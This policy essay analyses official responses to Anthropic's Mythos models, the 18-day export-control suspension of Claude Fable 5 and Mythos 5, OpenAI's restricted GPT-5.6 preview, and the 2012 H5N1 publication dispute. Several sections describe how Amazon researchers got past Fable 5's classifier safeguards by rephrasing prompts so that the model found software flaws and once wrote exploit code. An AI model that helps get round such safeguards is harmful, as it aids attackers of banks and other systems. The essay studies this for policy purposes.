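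Early access might have helped in April. Government testers could have used the 30 days to find out what Mythos Preview could do that existing models could not, and told the Treasury before it summoned the banks. But 30 days is too short to repair the flaws, and the software industry's convention is to allow 90 days before a finder publishes one. Early access for testers also doesn't help defenders such as the Fed, which was still waiting for access six weeks after Trump signed the order.

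The clearinghouse resembles the central office that *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposed two years earlier, and it faces a problem predicted in that paper. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank might expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by sending vulnerabilities to the government hub, Gold Eagle.

The scheme was voluntary and required no licence, so a developer could release its model without taking part. But the disclaimer applied only to the order, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to halt access to two of Anthropic's newer models.

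### What the reactions achieved

The clearest reductions in risk came from fixing software flaws. Anthropic said in a May 22 progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. One partner bank had used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5m transfer.

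Repairs went less well for open-source software. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and small teams who maintain such software, and they had repaired 75. Another 827 confirmed flaws had yet to be reported. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. Flaws had become easy to find, but there were too few people to check and repair them.

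Few of the official reactions dealt with that shortage. Financial regulators warned banks because those are the firms they supervise. The Treasury meeting took little effort and was a reasonable step, especially if it prompted the banks to start testing. The British declaration that the industry was "prepared", two weeks after the announcement, mostly offered reassurance. The May statement was more useful because it told firms what to do, though it described its advice as a collection of existing messages. None of this was an overreaction, since warnings impose little burden and Anthropic had already restricted the model. If anything, officials did too little where the repairs were slowest.

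Holding the model back also reduced risk, but only until other developers had something similar. Anthropic expected many companies to have comparable models soon, and by June it had released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos, more widely. The delay helped only to the extent that defenders completed repairs during it, so the repair backlog in open-source software was a bigger problem than the number of organisations on the access list.

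Some sceptics thought the whole affair was marketing. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic asked for trust while withholding the details. A company does gain attention by calling its product too dangerous to sell, but a government body ran the British tests, which showed a real advance in carrying out attacks.

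It is less certain that the model was also better at *finding* flaws. Mozilla found over ten times as many with Mythos Preview as with Claude Opus 4.6, but in a different version of Firefox and perhaps with more effort. Anthropic acknowledged in May that generally available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though it said they missed the most sophisticated ones. Spain's central bank, Banco de España, argued in *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) that there was reason for alarm even if Mythos was no better than its rivals, because it would still be another step in a steady improvement of attackers' tools. This supports strengthening defences more than it supports restricting a single model.

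Later evidence also weakened Anthropic's claims about severity. By May, reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated as serious. Of these, 1,587 were real, so the model was not mostly producing false alarms, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. The 89% agreement in the April sample had suggested that the ratings were more accurate, although the two samples may not be comparable.

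The complaint about missing details has held up best. Anthropic had a sound reason for secrecy while flaws remained open, and it expected more repairs as the 90-day period ran out. Five months after the launch, the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's claim of 421 fixes with its public ledger. The main ledger listed 82 entries from the standard public catalogue of flaws and 77 advisories from the code-hosting site GitHub, which add up to only 159. Other parts of the ledger gave different totals. Developers sometimes repair flaws without announcing it, which may explain some of the gap, but a regulator trying to judge whether the head start had worked could not have confirmed the 421 fixes from the public record.

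## Emergency orders: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump signed the executive order on frontier models, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used and went on general sale. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use either version without a licence, and that night the company switched both off worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days.

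Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Because a classifier sometimes misses dangerous requests, Anthropic set these to block many that were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls these extra refusals a "safety margin". A jailbreak can therefore get past a classifier without reaching anything dangerous, and much of the later dispute was about whether this jailbreak had reached anything dangerous.

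The US government knew the release was coming. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards with US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that officials had heard about the release date several times and had not objected.

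### From Amazon's report to the Commerce letter

Within two days of the release, researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon followed the normal first step in coordinated disclosure and told Anthropic.

The finding reached the cabinet partly by chance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the administration's response to Mythos Preview since April. Jassy did so the same day, and stressed that the cyber capabilities of *all* frontier models were a concern. The discovery of the jailbreak may have been less accidental. *How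 a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

Amazon's warning was more credible because the company had invested at least $13bn in Anthropic and so had a financial reason to keep quiet. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Those calls were strong corroboration if the companies had tested the model themselves, but added nothing if they had only heard about Amazon's report.

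Some officials already distrusted Anthropic's control over who used its models. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group of using Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

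Another alarming claim became public on the day Jassy spoke to Bessent. Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and named the head of the NSA as his source. An Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek quotes a US official as saying the testing took place through Project Glasswing. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that an official told another journalist that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised test of internal networks. The NSA declined to comment. Such a test may show that Mythos can help people who already have permission to probe a network, but it is poor evidence that an outsider could break in.

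The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. An administration official told Axios that colleagues had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down because of a "national security threat", and offered no further details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both versions were offline.

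### Why a ban on foreign nationals shut out everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story, reports that the requirement applied "until further notice" and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

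The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way of checking nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, who could legally have gone on using them. A company can estimate a customer's location from an internet address, but cannot tell from it whether a student in Boston is French or American. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have helped with the repair.

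Officials are unlikely to have objected to this result, since they had told the company to take the models down a few hours earlier. Export law gave them no obvious power to close an online service to Americans, but a ban on foreign nationals had the same effect.

The shutdown also affected a government agency, the NSA, which had reportedly pushed for the controls. According to Defense One, some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5, and the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, lost access because their authority to use the model came through Glasswing.

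### Three accounts of the same finding

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the government's account in a post on X. Anthropic published its own account within hours of the order. It had also asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. Moussouris created Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first programmes to reward people who report software flaws, and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee.

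| | Sacks and other officials | Anthropic | Moussouris |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did Amazon find? | A grave flaw that could help make a cyber weapon work | A narrow jailbreak that revealed minor, known flaws | Defensive work that a good model ought to do |
| Could other models do the same? | No other model posed the same national security risk | Yes, including weaker ones | Yes, including foreign ones |
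| What should have happened? | Anthropic should have fixed the flaw or withdrawn Fable 5 | The government should have followed a transparent process set out in law | The government should not have imposed controls |

Despite their different tones, the accounts agree that Amazon had got past a safeguard, that officials wanted the model fixed or withdrawn, and that Anthropic declined because it thought the jailbreak unimportant. The disagreement was about uplift, which is 1−s in the decision rule.

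Anthropic later tested this by giving other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, all identified the same flaws. Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw in only one case, and all eight other models Anthropic tried on that case, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. TechSpot reported that Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, had also read the research and agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

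These results are strong evidence that attackers gained nothing from Fable 5 on those tasks. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Every model could do this work, so the results don't show what the jailbreak might let the best model do on harder tasks. Officials may have feared that the same technique would unlock abilities that only Mythos 5 had.

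A more informative experiment would have tested the technique on tasks that Mythos 5 could complete and weaker models could not. Officials could have dismissed the jailbreak as minor if the jailbroken Fable 5 had refused or failed those tasks, whereas success would have made Anthropic's comparison with older models irrelevant. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but did not describe such an experiment.

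Moussouris's argument, which does not depend on uplift, is that defenders need a model to repair faulty code, explain why the repair matters and write a test that confirms it works. Such a test may also demonstrate the flaw to an attacker, so a safeguard that blocks the attacker's use will tend to block the defender's. Moussouris concluded that Amazon had not bypassed the guardrails at all. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* instead reports Moussouris as saying that the researchers had bypassed them with a series of prompts. The difference is partly one of wording. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for flaws but gave similar information in response to a different one, so the safeguard did not work as Anthropic intended, whether or not the result was dangerous.

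More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris, who also signed it, acknowledged that the other signatories had not read Amazon's report. The letter is therefore good evidence that defenders valued the models, but little evidence of how serious the jailbreak was.

Officials also objected to how Anthropic had reacted. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access. A developer's attitude is a legitimate concern, because a company that dismisses a minor report might also dismiss a serious one. But it doesn't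 increase the harm this jailbreak could do. Others suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied any connection. A judge ruled the Pentagon's decision illegal in August (NPR, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

### Did using the model count as an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a Commerce Department notice that immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without public rulemaking. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The letters suit emergencies because officials can act before a shipment leaves, but they also let officials avoid explaining their decisions to anyone except the recipient.

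The letter cited two legal powers. One was 15 CFR 744.22, which covers military-intelligence users and uses in a set of countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick named the risk of diversion to such users in the letter. But the order applied to foreign nationals from every country, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The government might answer that a Russian intelligence officer could pose as a customer from another country without Anthropic being able to tell. That is a better argument for checking customers' identities than for banning all foreign customers, including those whose identities Anthropic could confirm.

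The other power was 50 USC 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. This power suits a new AI model better, since it does not depend on a particular kind of user. But it covers only exports, so the department still had to show that using Fable 5 was an export.

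This is difficult for a hosted model, because when someone in Paris uses Fable 5, they send text to Anthropic's computers and get text back, and the weights don't move. For foreign nationals inside the United States, the government has to rely on the deemed export rule, which covers the release of controlled technology or source code. The rule therefore applies only if using the model counts as a release. When the Commerce Department revised its rules in 2016, it said that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal the technology. It also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations.

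The government's best reply relies on distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. If a rival can copy a model's abilities this way, providing enough answers looks more like handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that it can run. A skilled engineer can partly recover the source code from the object code, yet the deemed export rule explicitly excludes object code. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make providing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make providing access to a model a release.

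Rozenshtein thinks the government had at least a plausible case, and distinguishes three things it might have been trying to control: the model weights, particular outputs, and all access to the models. The weights fit export law best, but a control on them would apply only to foreign employees who handle them. Particular outputs might count as technology if they contained information necessary to build or use a controlled hacking tool. A ban on all access is the broadest control, and to defend it the government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous outputs. The legal dispute would then depend on the factual one about the jailbreak. Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs.

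The Biden administration had written a more specific rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of advanced models to the list of controlled technologies as entry 4E091. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had stifled American innovation. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the entry as not currently enforced. Even if it were enforced, a control on weights would not clearly cover customers who use a model without receiving its weights.

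In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. The bill suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover remote use. This evidence is not conclusive, because legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm a power an agency may already have, and the House is only one chamber.

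Lawyers disagreed about the order as a whole. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, found the government's case persuasive because export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. That precedent shows that the government can control a model even when nothing physical is shipped, but it does not explain why sending the model a question amounts to receiving the model.

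No court decided whether the order was lawful. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Anthropic's models, sued in federal court in Washington and asked a judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a July 31 notice from the law firm that represented the company. The Commerce Department can therefore send another developer the same kind of letter without either side knowing whether it is lawful.

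### How the controls ended

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met officials almost every day. By Tuesday the two sides had reached an impasse. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

On June 26 Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5. A second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic provide the model without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list contained more than 100 US companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time,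 and Fable 5 stayed under the original controls.

So the version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials were mainly concerned with who used the models. But most of these organisations were no more dangerous on June 12 than on June 26, and Lutnick could have attached a similar list to the first letter.

The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and customers began to regain access the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. That figure applies to one known technique and does not measure how well the classifier would block a new one.

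When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. But in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws. For the tasks Amazon had tried, the fix therefore sent people from one capable model to another. It reduced risk only if the technique would also have worked on harder tasks that Opus 4.8 could not do.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic disclosed this but didn't give a rate, and even a low rate can matter. If 100 of every million coding requests used the technique to do harm, a classifier that catches 99% of them would stop 99. If it also blocked an extra 1% of the harmless requests, it would stop about 10,000 legitimate ones, roughly 100 for every harmful one. These figures are invented, but without the real ones nobody outside the company can judge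 whether the new classifier was worthwhile.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. The 99% figure is evidence against the first prediction, at least for the exact technique. The second prediction was right. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos 5 and would have to use the more restricted version.

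CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic, its researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If they also meant the old ones, the department had shut down a model whose safeguards its own experts considered strong. The shutdown could still be consistent with that opinion, since strong safeguards can have one serious gap, but asking CAISI before sending the letter would have been useful.

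Anthropic also made four commitments:

- It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, before general release.
- It will promptly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards for testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
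- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

The second commitment most directly addresses what went wrong in June, when officials heard about the jailbreak from Amazon and had no agreed way to assess it with Anthropic. The first would probably not have prevented the dispute, because government testers had already worked on Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The commitments don't include a promise from the government to check a report or hear from the developer before issuing another order.

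### A milder response to GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. On June 26 OpenAI gave access to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

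OpenAI had been discussing the model with the government for a month. A source told Axios that CAISI tested it and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions (*Scoop*, 2026). The government then cleared a general release, which OpenAI scheduled for July 9 (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026). The limited preview therefore lasted 13 days.

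The delay to GPT-5.6 was only five days shorter than the controls on Anthropic, but it was far less disruptive. Fable 5's customers lost a model they were already using, whereas nobody had yet built a product or routine around GPT-5.6. OpenAI could also plan the launch around the tests.

Informal requests also have drawbacks. The request to OpenAI was voluntary, but it came less than two weeks after the Anthropic order, which one person familiar with the matter described to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". A company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court, and businesses left off the list of 20 cannot easily find out why. OpenAI said that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and developers.

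### Was the order justified?

Officials had good reasons to act quickly. Anthropic had said for months that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for the public, and a company with a large financial stake in Anthropic was warning that the public version's safeguards had failed. If the warning had been right about the full model, attackers could have used it against banks and hospitals within hours. Anthropic had also declined officials' request to act voluntarily, and a suspension would be easier to reverse than the damage from a successful attack. Loveless summarises this reasoning as stopping the export first and judging the technical merits later.

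This is a good argument for a suspension of a few days but a much weaker one for 18 days, because the later stage of adjudication could have started almost at once. Anthropic said on the evening of June 12 that it had compared the results in the report with what GPT-5.5 and other public models could do. CAISI could have repeated that comparison over the weekend and tried the technique on harder tasks. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), which proposes a statutory review agency, notes that it remains unclear whether any third party validated Amazon's claims before the order. In the decision rule, officials had reason to think p was high, since Amazon had found a jailbreak, but much less reason to think s was low.

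The order's scope was harder to defend than its speed. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from trusted partners, who already had the version with fewer safeguards. The suspicion of Chinese access was a better reason to review the list of partners, but Anthropic already prohibited use from within China and had reportedly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. As written, the order had the same gap as the one in the invented case, because criminals in the United States could still use Fable 5. In practice, it excluded everyone, which closed the gap but greatly increased the disruption.

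Officials could have ordered a narrower response, such as requiring Anthropic to send all requests involving software to an older model until testers had finished. Programmers would still have lost Fable 5, but people using it to translate documents or analyse medical data would have kept it. Anthropic later adopted a limited version of this approach by sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8. If the company could have set up the broader version within a day, a total shutdown fails the legal test of necessity, at least for this jailbreak.

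Even on the government's account, Anthropic had less than a day to respond before the order, and its source says that it had 90 minutes. Training a new classifier took far longer, so a demand to fix the flaw or withdraw the model was in effect a demand to withdraw it. Secrecy can justify withholding the details of a jailbreak from the public, but not from Anthropic, which had already seen Amazon's report. If officials had other evidence, for instance about China, they could have shown it to Anthropic employees with security clearances within a few days of the letter. Instead, the company had to guess which claims it needed to disprove.

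The order also didn't say what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. It applied "until further notice", and the reported demand for safeguards that nobody could bypass would have kept Fable 5 offline permanently. In practice, limited access to Mythos 5 returned after two weeks and the remaining controls ended four days later, a speed that a Commerce Department spokesman cited in the government's defence. But Anthropic was worth almost a trillion dollars and could send its senior engineers to meet officials every day. A small developer that received the same letter might have waited much longer. Lutnick could have protected such a company by making the order expire after a week unless CAISI found that the jailbroken model could do something dangerous that other available models could not.

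## Limits on publication: the H5N1 bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The order against Fable 5 came after its release, but governments have also tried to limit findings before publication. In December 2011 the US government asked two journals to leave the details out of two papers on bird flu, although it had paid for the research. Four months later it agreed that the journals should publish the papers in full.

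H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people. About 60% of people with confirmed infections had died, but Enemark (2017) notes in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* that the real death rate is probably much lower, because the figure leaves out unconfirmed cases. People had almost always caught the virus from birds, and nobody knew whether it could spread easily between mammals.

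Two research groups found that H5N1 bird flu might become able to spread through the air between people. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison each produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Fouchier's was a modified H5N1 virus, while Kawaoka's combined a gene from H5N1 with a less harmful flu virus. Health officials wanted the results because they suggested that a pandemic strain could arise in nature, but security officials worried that someone could use the papers to make one.

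Fouchier announced the work at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and said that someone had persuaded him to do something "really, really stupid". The speech caught the attention of counter-terrorism officials, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had commissioned such experiments years earlier on the advice of an expert panel, but nobody settled the security question until the papers were finished. A panel member told Nature, in an article that Scientific American republished as *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, that the panel had paid close attention to laboratory safety but that worries about misuse "didn't really surface".

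### The advisory board's two recommendations

The US government sent the manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power over publication. Following its advice was therefore voluntary, like the review of cryptography papers that some American researchers had accepted in the 1980s. On November 21, after more than five weeks of discussion, the board unanimously recommended that the journals, Science and Nature, publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and data that would let someone repeat the experiments.

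One member, Arturo Casadevall, disliked the idea of redaction at first but came to accept it because he decided the experiments were too easy to repeat. Another, Michael Osterholm, stressed that nobody could take the details back after publication. The Department of Health and Human Services accepted the advice. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) said the government was also working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them. The editors of both journals waited to see that system before deciding whether to cut anything, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*.

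On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible or used the viruses that already spread between ferrets. They later extended it to about a year. The pause gave governments time and reduced the chance of a laboratory accident, but it did not cover publication of the two manuscripts. The board had discussed a separate pause on publishing results of this kind.

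In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted papers under tight security. In their report, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they called redaction "not viable" and favoured full publication after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public. They saw no practical way to restrict the details to the right people, and thought a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the editors had removed because the methods were not new. Most of the participants were academic flu researchers with an interest in seeing the work published, but US officials soon ran into the same practical problem.

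The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's with some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because none of the viruses seemed both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. Fouchier had explained that his virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the animals' airways. The minority believed that Fouchier's virus was probably as harmful as the original H5N1 and that his paper was immediately usable.

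They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected that knowing the mutations would help health officials recognise dangerous strains in animals and choose vaccines. The minority replied that surveillance was too slow to catch such a strain before it spread, and that looking for the laboratory's mutations might distract from different ones arising in nature. In the decision rule, the two sides had different values for h, the harm from misuse, and for c, the loss from withholding the details. Neither side based its vote on doubts about whether the experiments had worked.

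The board's reversal is weak evidence that it overreacted in November, when it chose redaction over full publication. In March, NIH director Francis Collins told members that the government could not quickly set up a system for selective release, so they had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Kenneth Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that officials had found they "couldn't make redaction work" and that no agency was willing to take it on. Several members still preferred controlled access after the vote.

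Osterholm complained in a letter that the presentations at the March meeting had favoured publication. NIH also had a conflict of interest, since it had funded the experiments, managed the board and paid for some members' own research. Michael Imperiale, who voted to publish both papers, admitted that he had thought about the risk of offending a funder, but said he had followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH funded much of the country's work on pathogens, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous".

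Collins and the health secretary accepted the new advice on April 20. Nature published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, and Science published Fouchier's in June. A delay of some months was reasonable because publication is irreversible, and the delay produced better information about the danger. But the most important clarification came from Fouchier, and questioning him thoroughly in October might have produced it much sooner.

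### The Dutch export licence

Many Dutch officials wanted to stop Fouchier's paper, but export law was the only tool they had. EU Regulation 428/2009 required permission to send listed dual-use technology outside the EU, including by email, and the list covered highly pathogenic H5 flu viruses. Because Science is an American journal, the Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence before submitting the revised manuscript, although the first version had already been in the United States for about six months. Nobody in Europe had previously needed such a licence to submit a paper.

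Fouchier argued that the regulation exempts basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported that he planned to publish without a licence, despite a possible six years in prison or a fine of $102,000. After the government met with scientists and security experts in The Hague, he applied for one under protest.

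The Dutch government granted the export licence on April 27. Bleker, the responsible state secretary, told parliament in a short letter, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), that he had taken into account the US board's favourable advice and the US government's acceptance of it. This reasoning was partly circular. Export rules had helped make limited sharing impractical, which pushed the board towards full publication. The Dutch government then cited the board's advice as a reason to grant the licence.

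Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court, and in September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. The court held that the study was not already in the public domain, because it went beyond known methods. It also held that the research was not basic, because making an airborne virus was a practical goal. The first argument is sound, since familiar techniques can produce new information. Under the second, much of laboratory biology would count as applied research, since most experiments aim to produce something specific in order to learn from it.

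An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in mid-2015 without deciding whether the research was basic. The judges reasoned that Erasmus had suffered no damage because it had received its licence, so the lower court should never have heard the case. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity expert, told Arms Control Law that most people thought scientists must still apply for a licence, and that anyone who objects must sue before applying. A scientist who wants a ruling must therefore hold back a paper while the case proceeds, possibly for years. As with the lawsuit over Fable 5, the restriction ended before a court had settled whether it was lawful.

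The licence requirement was also badly targeted. Van der Bruggen thought a paper in a Dutch journal might formally need no licence, even though people worldwide could read it within minutes, and neither court addressed this.

### Why redaction failed

Redaction was supposed to keep the details from terrorists while health officials and flu researchers still received them, but export law made that sharing much harder. In the United States, the results of basic research are normally exempt from export controls only if researchers share them openly, according to GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012). Fouchier and Kawaoka could have published everything without an American licence, but when they agreed to limit distribution, they lost the exemption, and both US and Dutch controls applied. Even the foreign experts at the board's March meeting could read the revised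 papers only after both governments had issued special licences, and they had to return their copies.

Officials also had to decide who qualified for access, who would vet them and who would be responsible for a leak. Freedom-of-information laws abroad could force a health ministry to release what it received. Countries with outbreaks also had political objections. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO members had agreed to share flu viruses in return for some of the benefits of research on them. Officials in Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, thought redaction looked like a plan to withhold those benefits.

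By then the details were not very secret. The board's 22 voting members and about two dozen advisers and non-voting members had worked on the papers, the participants in Geneva had read them, and Fouchier had described the approach to an audience in Malta. Most of these people were trustworthy, but every additional reader made a leak more likely. Anyone who had heard that the experiment worked also knew it was worth trying. Redaction might still have stopped an amateur, but it would have been less effective against a skilled team.

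Neither the US nor the Dutch government could control both papers. The United States had paid for Fouchier's research but had no direct authority over what a scientist in Rotterdam published, which was subject to Dutch law. The Dutch government had no direct authority over Kawaoka. American law also did not prevent scientists from putting their results on the internet themselves.

Much of this was foreseeable. The policy scholar John Steinbruner and collaborators had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need a system for distributing such information. The board itself had recommended in 2007 that the government develop strategies for restricted publication. The government may have neglected the problem partly because cases are so rare. In more than a decade it asked the board to review only six manuscripts, according to a statement published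 by the National Academies. An agency has little incentive to build a system it will use every other year, but it cannot build one in the few weeks available once a dangerous manuscript arrives.

Enemark proposes that governments issue permits for "targeted export", which would let scientists send the complete paper to approved recipients instead of publishing it in a journal. This would meet the editors' main objection to redaction, that legitimate researchers would not get the details, although Enemark concedes that it would do less for the scientists' careers. A bigger weakness is that the scheme could keep the findings from individuals and small groups, but not from a state that wanted to misuse them. To avoid suspicion of a secret weapons programme, the government would also send the findings to diplomats from every country in the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such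 weapons.

### The March 2012 policy and the problem with lists

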